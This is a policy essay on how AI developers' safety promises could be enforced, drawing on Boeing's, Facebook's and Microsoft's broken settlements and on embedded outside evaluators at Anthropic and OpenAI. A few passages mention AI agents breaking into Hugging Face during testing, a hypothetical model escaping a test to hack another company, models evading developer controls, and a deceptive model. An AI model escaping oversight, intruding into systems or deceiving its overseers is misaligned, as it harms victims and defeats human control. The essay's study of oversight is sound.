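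The complaint also describes conduct that may have breached the memorandum, though Bonta's office does not call it a breach. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported this as one of the suit's main accusations. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to give the same office "timely information about its operations" as part of their regular meetings. If the accusation is true, those meetings gave the state little insight into the company.

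The 2025 agreement did not stop Bonta from suing, because it settled only the restructuring question and left each side's other rights intact. Informal labor settlements also cover only the case at hand.

### Could a state undo the restructuring?

A labor-style reversion would return OpenAI to its position in October 2025, with the restructuring undone or at least open to challenge again. The memorandum has no procedure for this. Bonta's reservation of rights might let him ask a court to order it, but the court would have to weigh the effect on people who have bought shares since then.

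There are many of them. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Microsoft holds about 27% of the company under the new structure. Reversing all this because the company was late with an annual report would be a far larger forfeiture than the one the Third Circuit refused to impose on the waxing salon. Even after a serious breach, a judge would probably prefer a narrower order, such as one requiring the company to submit its tests to the safety committee.

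The day after OpenAI's restructuring closed, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, promised to keep fighting it, arguing that the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a hasty deal (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025)). The new structure was still in place in September 2026, four months after Kolter and Taylor testified at the trial.

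OpenAI's agreement therefore combines features of both kinds of labor settlement. As in an informal settlement, the authority gave up a legal claim without obtaining an order, so OpenAI would not be in contempt of court if it broke a promise. As in a formal settlement, the obligations continue indefinitely and OpenAI can't withdraw. OpenAI also wrote its main safety rule into its certificate of incorporation, which neither kind of labor settlement requires an employer to do. The agreement lacks the default clause and suspended claim that deter employers from breaking an informal settlement.

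The restructuring will become harder to reverse if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project's California branch has asked Bonta to revisit the agreement before any public offering. The memorandum may not give him another opportunity, because it would require 21 days' notice of an offering only if the offering also changed who controls the company, altered the mission or weakened the Class N shares.

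## How well have similar agreements worked in other fields?

OpenAI's agreements with the states are about a year old, but government agencies have been offering companies leniency in exchange for promises for decades. Breaking those promises has cost a few companies hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In other cases, the agency could have returned to its original claim but chose not to.

### Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement

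A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is the closest equivalent outside labor law to an informal settlement with a default clause. Prosecutors charge a company with a crime but postpone the trial while the company keeps certain promises, usually for two or three years. If it keeps them, prosecutors drop the charge. A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) is similar, but prosecutors usually file no charge in court.

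Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge* (Yamat and Stengle, 2025) reports that in both crashes flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government because two of the company's technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration officials who decide how much training pilots need for a new plane.

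The Department signed a DPA with Boeing at the same time. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and to run an effective program for preventing and detecting fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* made it easy, on paper, to return to the charge:

- The Department had "sole discretion" to decide whether Boeing had broken the agreement. It could then extend the agreement by up to a year, prosecute, or both.
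- After a notice of breach, Boeing had 30 days to explain itself in writing and describe what it had done to fix the problem. The Department had to consider the reply but did not have to accept it.
- Boeing admitted the facts behind the charge when it signed, and agreed not to dispute them in any later prosecution.
- The legal time limit for bringing the charge stopped running for the three-year term and one more year.

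The admission serves the same purpose as the NLRB's default clause, but it took effect when Boeing signed rather than on breach. Boeing also could not contradict the admission in public. If a spokesperson did, Boeing would be in breach unless it repudiated the statement within five business days of being notified.

On January 5, 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with prosecutors ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. The agreement gave prosecutors six months after the term to look for breaches. In a letter to the court that May, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) said Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design and enforce an adequate anti-fraud program, rather than through the accident itself.

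At first, reversion worked much as intended. Facing the original charge, Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement that December, partly because it gave Boeing a veto over the choice of an independent monitor. Instead of going to trial, the U.S. Department of Justice, by then under a new administration, signed a *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing in May and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

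| | DPA, January 2021 | Proposed plea, July 2024 | NPA, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Money for victims' families | $500 million | For the court to decide | $444.5 million |
| Outside supervision | None beyond Boeing's reports to prosecutors | Independent monitor for three years | Consultant chosen by Boeing |
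| Required spending on compliance and safety | No set amount | $455 million | $455 million |

The Department defended the new deal by citing the risk of losing at trial. A jury had already acquitted one of the two pilots. Boeing (2024) had also argued in a court filing that prosecutors would first have to prove a material breach of the DPA at a hearing, and that the charge could not proceed if they failed.

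O'Connor found neither point persuasive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) calls the claimed risk of losing "unserious", since prosecutors had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer. Boeing had also agreed to let the Department decide whether it was in breach. O'Connor still granted the dismissal, because a judge may not refuse one merely for disagreeing with prosecutors about the public interest.

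Boeing's argument about the breach was probably stronger than O'Connor allowed. Boeing relied on a 1998 decision by the appeals court that covers Texas, but it is less clear how that decision applies to a company that gave prosecutors sole discretion. In the waxing salon case, too, a court looked closely at an alleged breach even though the salon had signed a very broad default clause.

Some of the victims' families also argued that the time limit on the charge had run out, so prosecutors could not file it again if Boeing broke the NPA. O'Connor did not resolve this. If the families are right, prosecutors can no longer use the original charge to enforce Boeing's latest promises. The families lost in the appeals court in 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, a running summary of the case. The court held that the federal law on victims' rights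 gave it no power to review the substance of the dismissal.

Boeing's breach therefore cost it about $1.1 billion, including the money it must spend on its own safety and compliance programs, but no conviction.

### How often prosecutors act on a breach

*Soft on Corporate Crime* (Claypool 2019), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 535 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements since 1992. It found only seven cases in which the Justice Department had punished a company for breaking its promise not to offend again. The department merely extended the agreement in four of those cases and prosecuted in the other three, or 0.6% of all the agreements.

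Other figures in the report suggest that prosecutors let breaches go, so that rate may not mean that most companies behaved well. Twelve companies faced a new federal criminal case before an earlier agreement had expired, and nine more did within 18 months afterwards. The Department treated none of these cases as a breach. Public Citizen campaigns for tougher prosecution, and some of the new cases may have concerned crimes committed before or after the agreement's term. Still, these 21 apparent breaches are three times the number that prosecutors acted on.

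Enforcement then picked up for a while. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Signals Corporate Crime Shifts in Pair of Fraud Settlements* describes a guilty plea by the British bank NatWest, in which the Department stressed that the bank had broken an earlier agreement. The next case was Ericsson, a Swedish telecommunications company that had signed a DPA over foreign bribery in 2019 but failed to hand over everything it knew about its conduct in Djibouti, China and Iraq. In March 2023 it agreed to plead guilty to the two charges that the DPA had deferred. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2023), it also agreed to pay about $206 million more, partly because it lost a 15% discount for cooperating.

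Ericsson's case is a nearly pure example of reversion, because prosecutors brought back both the old charges and the part of the penalty they had waived. The case was also unusual. Public Citizen's *The Usual Corporate Suspects* called the breach notices to Ericsson and NatWest "nearly unprecedented", and *Why Ericsson DPA Breach Is Precedent-Setting* (Koukios and Maneval, 2023) also described breaches of DPAs as rare.

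Prosecutors can also release a company from its agreement early. In 2025 the Justice Department reviewed its foreign bribery cases on President Trump's orders and ended at least four deferred prosecution agreements and one non-prosecution agreement ahead of schedule, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A company that expects political priorities to change has less reason to fear prosecution on the charge already filed.

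It is hard to say whether deferred prosecution agreements improve corporate conduct. *Corporate Crime* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the Justice Department had no measures of how well the agreements worked.

### Why the SEC stopped forbidding denials

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, long used a weaker term than Boeing's admission. From 1972, it would settle a case involving a sanction only if the defendant promised not to publicly deny the SEC's allegations, though the defendant usually did not have to admit them. If a defendant broke the promise, the SEC could ask a court to set aside the settlement and then litigate the original case.

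The SEC ended its no-deny settlement policy in May 2026 and said it would not enforce the promises earlier defendants made under it. The SEC knew of no case in more than fifty years that it had tried to reopen over a denial, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Rescinds No-Deny Settlement Policy in Enforcement Actions* (2026).

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, dropped its own version in June. It did not know of any reopened case either. Its Federal Register notice, *Rescission of Policy Relating to the Acceptance of Settlements*, explains that memories fade and evidence disappears over the years, so the agency becomes less willing to revive a case and a court becomes less willing to allow it. The agency would also have to prove its allegations from the beginning, just because someone had made a remark it disliked.

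Both agencies argued that they were only doing what most of the federal government, including the Justice Department, already did. Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the comparison with the Justice Department is limited because prosecutors typically require companies to admit the facts in deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements, as well as forbidding denials. The admission is more valuable than the ban on denials because it preserves the case against the company, while the ban mostly protects the agency's reputation.

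### Facebook and the FTC

An FTC consent order resembles a formal labor settlement. The company agrees to the order, usually without admitting that it broke the law, and the FTC closes the case rather than keeping the claim on hold. The company must then obey the order, typically for 20 years, and can owe civil penalties for each violation. If the company contests an alleged violation, the government must prove the violation in federal court before it can collect penalties, but it need not prove the original deception.

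The FTC first accused Facebook in 2011 of misleading users about who could see their information. The resulting order took effect in 2012. According to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*, the order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting the privacy of users' data and required the company to maintain a reasonable privacy program. An independent assessor also had to review the program every two years.

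In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. The FTC investigated Facebook for more than a year and announced in July 2019 that the company would pay a record $5 billion and accept new restrictions (FTC, 2019). Five of the six counts in the complaint rested on the 2012 order, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2019). In a separate statement (FTC, 2019), the commissioners who voted for the settlement said Facebook had let financial considerations affect how it enforced its rules on outside companies' use of data.

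The order made a penalty of this size possible, since the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. The amount, $5 billion or about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, was still controversial. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented because the settlement did little about the profits Facebook had made from its data practices. Facebook reported strong quarterly earnings on the day the settlement was announced.

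The order was much less useful for revealing the problem than for punishing it. The accounting firm PwC, Facebook's assessor, told the FTC that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively from early 2015 to early 2017. Facebook learned during that period that the quiz app's developer had passed user data to Cambridge Analytica.

Like Facebook, Google and Twitter have paid for breaking FTC orders: Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 and Twitter paid $150 million in 2022, both over misleading statements to users. These cases show that the FTC sometimes enforces its orders, but not how many violations it misses.

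### Microsoft's missing choice screen

The European Commission can close an antitrust investigation by accepting commitments from the company under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on antitrust procedure. It makes the commitments binding without deciding whether the company broke the law. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the investigation or fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for the breach itself. The Commission decides whether there has been a breach, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts.

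In 2009 the European Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had abused its dominance by tying its browser, Internet Explorer, to Windows. Microsoft promised to show European users a screen where they could pick a rival browser, and the Commission made this binding until 2014. The screen appeared in March 2010. According to SCL's *Microsoft Fined by EU Commission*, users had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by that November.

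Microsoft then left the screen out of an update to Windows 7 from May 2011 until July 2012, so 15 million people never saw it, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). Microsoft acknowledged the failure and blamed a technical error. In March 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million, about 1% of its annual turnover. The law firm Jones Day noted in its *Antitrust Alert* that no company had been fined for breaking such commitments before. The Commission had by then had the power to impose such fines for almost nine years.

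The Commission chose to fine Microsoft rather than reopen the case, so it did not have to prove that the company's original conduct was illegal. Joaquín Almunia, the EU's competition commissioner, called a failure to comply with binding commitments "a very serious infringement", according to Insurance Journal's *EU Fines Microsoft $731 Million for Breaking Browser Choice Promise* (2013).

It still took 14 months for anyone to document that the screen was missing, though anybody who set up an affected computer could have noticed. The Commission had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons was surprised that the Commission had not required a monitoring trustee, an independent expert paid by the company. Microsoft had been required to appoint one in an earlier antitrust case, in which the Commission fined it €280.5 million and then €899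 million for failing to comply.

### Assurances and undertakings

The lightest of these arrangements is the assurance of voluntary compliance, which state attorneys general use in consumer protection cases. Texas used one in September 2024 to settle with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI software summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the software.

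Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, claiming in effect that its software almost never invented something dangerous. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and that the company had misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that for five years it would explain how it calculated any such figure it advertised, or have an independent auditor check it, and would tell customers about harmful uses of its products.

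Under Texas law, a company that signs one of these assurances does not admit a violation, and the attorney general may reopen the matter at any time. If the company breaks the assurance, the breach is prima facie evidence that it violated the consumer protection law, so a court may presume a violation unless the company disproves it. The NLRB's default clause, by contrast, allows no rebuttal. There appears to be no national count of how often companies break such assurances or what happens when they do.

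Australia has used a more formal version, the enforceable undertaking, since the 1990s. Under section 87B of its competition and consumer law, a company can offer the regulator a written undertaking, often instead of facing a lawsuit. The company can withdraw or change the undertaking only with the regulator's consent. If the regulator believes the company has broken the undertaking, it can go to court. If the court agrees, it can order the company to comply, compensate anyone harmed, or hand over whatever it gained from the breach.

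A court can enforce an undertaking without a trial over the original conduct, though few breaches seem to reach court. The financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, can also accept undertakings, and its use of them drew heavy criticism. A public inquiry led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne concluded in 2019 that the regulator had been too ready to negotiate with large banks and too reluctant to take them to court. Hayne urged it to begin each case by asking why it should not litigate.

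### Does the threat of escalation work?

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave the best-known defense of light enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They described enforcement as a pyramid in which a regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion. If the company does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings and fines, and finally to criminal charges and the loss of a license. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

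The argument draws on game theory. If a company and a regulator met only once, the company would gain by cheating a lenient regulator, and the regulator would do better to be tough with a company it expected to cheat. The resulting fight would leave both worse off than if they had cooperated. But they usually meet many times, so the regulator can begin by cooperating and retaliate only when the company cheats, a strategy called tit for tat. The company then no longer gains by cheating, provided it expects the regulator to retaliate.

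Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that regulators with severe sanctions could be gentle most of the time. They also warned that a regulator with only one drastic sanction may never dare to use it, and that companies will notice. Boeing's case partly fits the warning. Prosecutors had a milder option, extending the agreement, but their only severe sanction was a criminal case. Claypool notes that a company can lose its government contracts over such a case, and Boeing is one of the largest US defense contractors.

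The evidence supports the theory in part. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program that the US chemical industry adopted after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. At the time, the program had no explicit penalties for members that ignored it. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the program.

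In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial plants that had promised US regulators to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them heavily, but also when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor records were less likely to follow through, which supports the NLRB's practice of seeking formal settlements from repeat violators. The finding on threats fits the labor model less well, because employers settle with the NLRB to avoid prosecution.

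Other studies suggest that regulators find a tit-for-tat strategy hard to carry out. *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) surveyed Australian businesses that had dealt with the competition regulator. It found little sign that the regulator's staff behaved in a tit-for-tat way, but some evidence that companies' conduct improved when staff did. A Dutch study of food safety inspections (Mascini and van Wijk, 2009) found that inspectors disagreed about how strict to be in similar cases, and that businesses often experienced inspectors as harsher than the inspectors had meant to be.

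These studies are relevant to the broader idea that companies keep promises better when somebody is watching and can respond. None of them tested an agreement under which a breach revives an old claim.

### What gave some agreements force

The arrangements differ most in what the agency has to prove after a breach.

| | What goes on hold | Who decides that there was a breach | What the agency must then prove | Known use |
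|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution agreement | A criminal charge | Prosecutors, perhaps subject to a court | The original crime, using admitted facts | Three prosecutions in 535 DPAs and NPAs by 2019 |
| SEC settlement with a ban on denials | Nothing, but the SEC could ask to reopen the case | A court | The original allegations | None known |
| FTC consent order | Nothing; the order closes the case | A court, unless the company settles | Only the breach | Facebook, Google and Twitter, among others |
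| EU antitrust commitments | An antitrust investigation | The European Commission | Only the breach, if it seeks a fine | First fine after almost nine years |
| Texas assurance of voluntary compliance | A consumer protection claim | A court | The breach, which creates a presumption of a violation | No public count |
| Australian enforceable undertaking | Usually a lawsuit | A court | Only the breach | Few court cases |

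The FTC and the European Commission penalized Facebook and Microsoft for the breach itself, so neither regulator had to return to a case that was years old, and each could choose a penalty well short of ruin. The SEC could respond to a denial only by reopening the whole case, so it never did. Prosecutors were in a better position with Boeing because they had a confession, but the agreement named no sanction between an extension of up to a year and a criminal prosecution, and they eventually settled for money. With Ericsson as the main exception, these examples favor formal settlements, which create an order with its own consequences, over informal ones, which only revive an old accusation.

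These cases are a small and biased sample, since a breach that no agency pursues usually leaves no public record. They are also better evidence of how breaches are punished than of whether agreements prevent them. Facebook's order was six years old when the Cambridge Analytica story broke, and Boeing had been reporting to prosecutors for three years when a door panel blew off one of its planes in January 2024.

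The way these breaches came to light is less encouraging. The Justice Department declared Boeing in breach after an in-flight accident, the FTC opened its investigation of Facebook after newspaper reports, and the European Commission acted against Microsoft after outsiders reported that the browser choice screen was missing. All three companies had been submitting the reports or assessments their agreements required.

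## How could a two-tier agreement with an AI developer be written?

Anyone drafting such an agreement would first have to decide what happens if the developer breaks its promises. The developer could face an old legal claim again, lose a benefit, owe a sum it agreed to in advance, or go back to having no obligation.

### What a broken promise would revert to

Only a suspended claim matches an informal labor settlement. It needs no new legislation where SB 53, consumer law or the EU AI Act already covers the conduct, and it works best where the legal duty is clear. CSIS reports that Illinois requires outside evaluations of frontier models, while lawmakers in California and New York dropped that requirement before passing their bills. It is much easier for a prosecutor to prove that an outside evaluation never took place than to prove that a company's own evaluation was inadequate.

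But an authority can only suspend a claim it has, so this approach does not reach developers that nobody has accused of anything. A benefit that the government can withdraw would reach them. It could be a safe harbor, which protects companies from certain lawsuits if they follow stated rules, or official approval to release a model. Both would need new legislation, and the details would matter. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The government would have to test the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline, so there would be no approval to withdraw. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

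Government contracts are easier to use, because an agency can usually write safety terms into a contract without a new law. However, an agency that depends on a model would hurt itself by canceling the contract, so a six-month ban on new contracts would be a more believable threat. Export controls might also work. According to CSIS, the federal government barred people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12. In principle, the government could lift a restriction like that in return for security promises and restore it if the developer broke them.

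An agreed payment needs no new legislation either. The developer signs a contract promising to pay a fixed sum for each kind of breach, perhaps from money a bank already holds. Courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the likely harm, though they allow some leeway when the harm is hard to measure, as with a missing safety test. The bigger difficulty is that a developer facing no accusation has little reason to sign unless a large customer or an insurer insists. Payments are more useful inside a settlement, as a response to breaches too small to justify reviving the whole claim.

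Most current promises by AI developers have no fallback terms that apply if they are broken. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. That prospect gives the industry as a whole some reason to keep its promises, but it only weakly deters any one company from breaking them, because new rules would apply equally to the companies that had kept their word.

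### Who could sign for the public

A state attorney general is the most practical choice, because an official who can sue can generally also agree not to. Under section 63(15) of New York's Executive Law, the attorney general can accept an "assurance of discontinuance" instead of suing. If the company breaks the assurance, a court may presume that it violated the underlying law, much as in Texas. The same official will enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027, so New York could sign an informal agreement with a frontier developer without new legislation. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law, and has a pending case against OpenAI. In either state, the formal tier could be a court judgment that both sides had agreed to.

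Federal resistance makes state claims less secure. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers cumbersome. An executive order can't override a state law, but Congress can, and a court can strike one down. If either happened to SB 53, a suspended claim based on it would disappear, and nothing would enforce the developer's promises. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws years before a federal replacement was working.

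A drafter could reduce this risk by suspending a consumer law claim alongside the AI claim. OpenAI's proposal would override state rules only on "the same frontier safety risks". Khan expects years of litigation over where frontier safety ends and ordinary consumer protection begins. Still, a claim that a company misled its customers would have a reasonable chance of surviving. A court judgment already in force would too, although the developer could ask the court to lift it if the law changed.

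The FTC's authority covers the whole country, and federal limits on state AI laws would not affect it. This authority suits the formal tier better than the informal one, because a claim that usually carries no fine would be a weak threat to hold in reserve.

The European Commission could use Article 93 of the AI Act, but the article does not specify whether the Commission may reopen a matter after a breach, so the commitments should. The Commission's authority is weakest before a model reaches the market, when some of the most dangerous testing takes place.

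A new federal body could combine technical skill with national authority. The closest existing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government center with agreements to test AI models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But CAISI enforces no law against these companies, so it has no claim to suspend. Congress would have to give it the power to bring one, and decide whether to separate the officials who accuse a developer from those who judge it, as the NLRB does. The states already have that separation, because an attorney general has to persuade an independent judge.

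### Promises that someone can check

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. A promise to keep models "under control" would therefore be nearly unenforceable, and much harder to judge than a promise to take specific steps. For instance, the developer could agree to run six named tests on the final version of every new model, spend at least a stated amount of computing power on each test, and finish 14 days before release.

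Even a promise like that depends on its definitions, such as whether a model counts as released when the developer gives it to a few business partners or when its own staff start using it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so an agreement limited to public releases would not have covered them. Khan complains that OpenAI's proposal never defines "severe risk", although several provisions depend on the term. She compares it with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which after four years still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

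Danger thresholds are especially awkward triggers for a duty. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had promised an authority extra safeguards above that threshold, the two sides could have disagreed in good faith about whether the duty had begun. The drafter could avoid this dispute by choosing a trigger that anyone can check, such as the amount of computing used in training, or by naming an outside evaluator whose decision is final.

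The developer should also have to prove that it complied. Before each release, a senior officer would sign a statement that the tests were complete and attach the records. The authority could assume that any test missing from the records never happened. The public might see a redacted version, but Khan suggests that a regulator should hold the full one. Khan also suggests that somebody other than the developer should settle disputes over redactions.

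### Notice, cure and materiality

The NLRB's 14-day cure period would suit a late document, but it would be far too long for a model already available to millions of people without a required test for biological or cyber risk. An agreement could set two deadlines, giving the developer 48 hours after notice to withdraw the model and 14 days to run the test. The notice should state exactly what would cure the breach, unlike the notice in *Pacific Bell*.

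If a model escapes during a badly supervised test and breaks into another company's systems, the developer can still warn the victims, stop similar tests and pay for an outside investigation. The agreement could accept those steps as a cure for the breach if the developer made an honest mistake, but allow no cure period if it acted deliberately or concealed what it had done.

The drafter should also list the breaches serious enough to revive the claim. These could include releasing a model without a required test, shutting out an evaluator, and making a false statement to the authority. The developer would pay a fixed amount per day for a report filed late or in the wrong format, and three such lapses in a year might together count as a serious breach. After the waxing salon's case, a court is unlikely to revive a claim over a term that mattered to nobody, so the agreement should explain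 why each important term is there. It might note that tests must cover the final version of a model because further training can give it new abilities.

After a serious breach, the authority should be able to ask the court to penalize the original violation, enforce the promises, or both, much as Abruzzo's wording allowed.

### What the developer admits, and for how long

The simplest way to define the suspended claim is to attach a draft complaint to the agreement. The NLRB's clause lets the revived complaint include both the original accusations and the facts that give the Board authority over the employer, such as its involvement in interstate commerce. A California agreement could similarly have the developer accept that it exceeds SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds. Otherwise the developer might spend a year arguing that the law did not apply to it.

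An AI developer would resist both the NLRB's default clause and an admission like Boeing's, partly because customers and investors might use its admissions in their own lawsuits. The agreement could limit any admission to the authority's own case. It could also say that a serious breach creates only a presumption that the original allegations were true, unless the breach was deliberate or concealed, in which case it would count as an admission. The developer could still dispute whether it had broken the agreement and how large the penalty should be.

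Under section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, the state generally has only one year to sue for a penalty set by statute. The claim could therefore expire before a two-year agreement ended, unless the developer agreed in writing to pause the time limit. The pause should continue after the agreement ends, as Boeing's did, so that the authority has time to investigate a late breach. An AI developer should also have to keep its test records and a copy of the model, because nobody could later run the missing test if the model had been deleted.

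### Changing the promises and moving to an order

Unlike SB 53, a labor-style agreement would require the developer to get approval before changing its promises. But AI tests go out of date quickly, and a developer shouldn't have to keep running one that every new model passes easily. It could propose a replacement, an outside evaluator could check that the new test was at least as demanding, and the authority would have ten working days to answer. If the authority did not answer, the old test would stay in force. Khan argues that anyone revising binding requirements should consult the public and give reasons, partly to keep the companies with the most technical knowledge from writing the rules. An authority could partly address this concern by publishing each change with its reasons.

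The agreement should also specify what moves a developer to the formal tier. Reasonable triggers would be a serious breach that the developer failed to cure, a second serious breach even if it cured both, or any deliberate false statement. A developer with a record of violations might have to start in the formal tier, as repeat violators often do at the NLRB.

Negotiating a court order after a breach could take months, so the developer could sign the proposed order at the start, and the authority would file it only if one of the triggers occurred. A judge would still have to approve it. The order should last longer than the informal agreement and cover future models.

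### How anyone would find a breach

After the Boeing, Facebook and Microsoft cases, an authority should not rely on a developer's own statements. An agreement could extend SB 53's whistleblower protections to everyone who works on the promised tests. It could also place outside evaluators in the company, which Anthropic and OpenAI both began to allow in late 2026, on quite different terms.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether companies kept their safety commitments and report incidents. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment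 staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared the team to the examiners who work inside large banks.

METR is less independent than bank examiners, who work for the government and whom a bank cannot dismiss. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Funding raises a similar problem with another evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. By December 15, Anthropic plans to propose ways for governments to support such evaluators.

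OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four had narrower assignments than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than oversight (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research's assignment, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is closer to what a labor-style agreement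 would need. Apollo will examine whether models try to get around OpenAI's controls, both in training and when OpenAI's staff use the models.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
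| What the company can redact | Agreed categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic decides what falls into the categories | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research can prove it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

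NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes further restrictions. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

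The companies have a legitimate reason for caution. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that they feared evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators based at one company from working at another at the same time. But some trade secrets are also evidence about risk, such as a training method that made a model deceptive. A ban on working at two companies at once would also make it harder to compare companies. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

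In return, Apollo Research and Transluce may tell the public how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. METR had a similar right in its November review, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. Readers can then tell where the evidence is incomplete, but a prosecutor would need the missing evidence to prove a breach.

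Under a labor-style agreement, the developer could keep some control over what evaluators publish but none over what they tell the authority. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An agreement could require that the attorney general also receive them, including anything about internal models. It could let the attorney general approve the evaluators, pay them from a fund the developer finances, and prevent the developer from dismissing them without permission.

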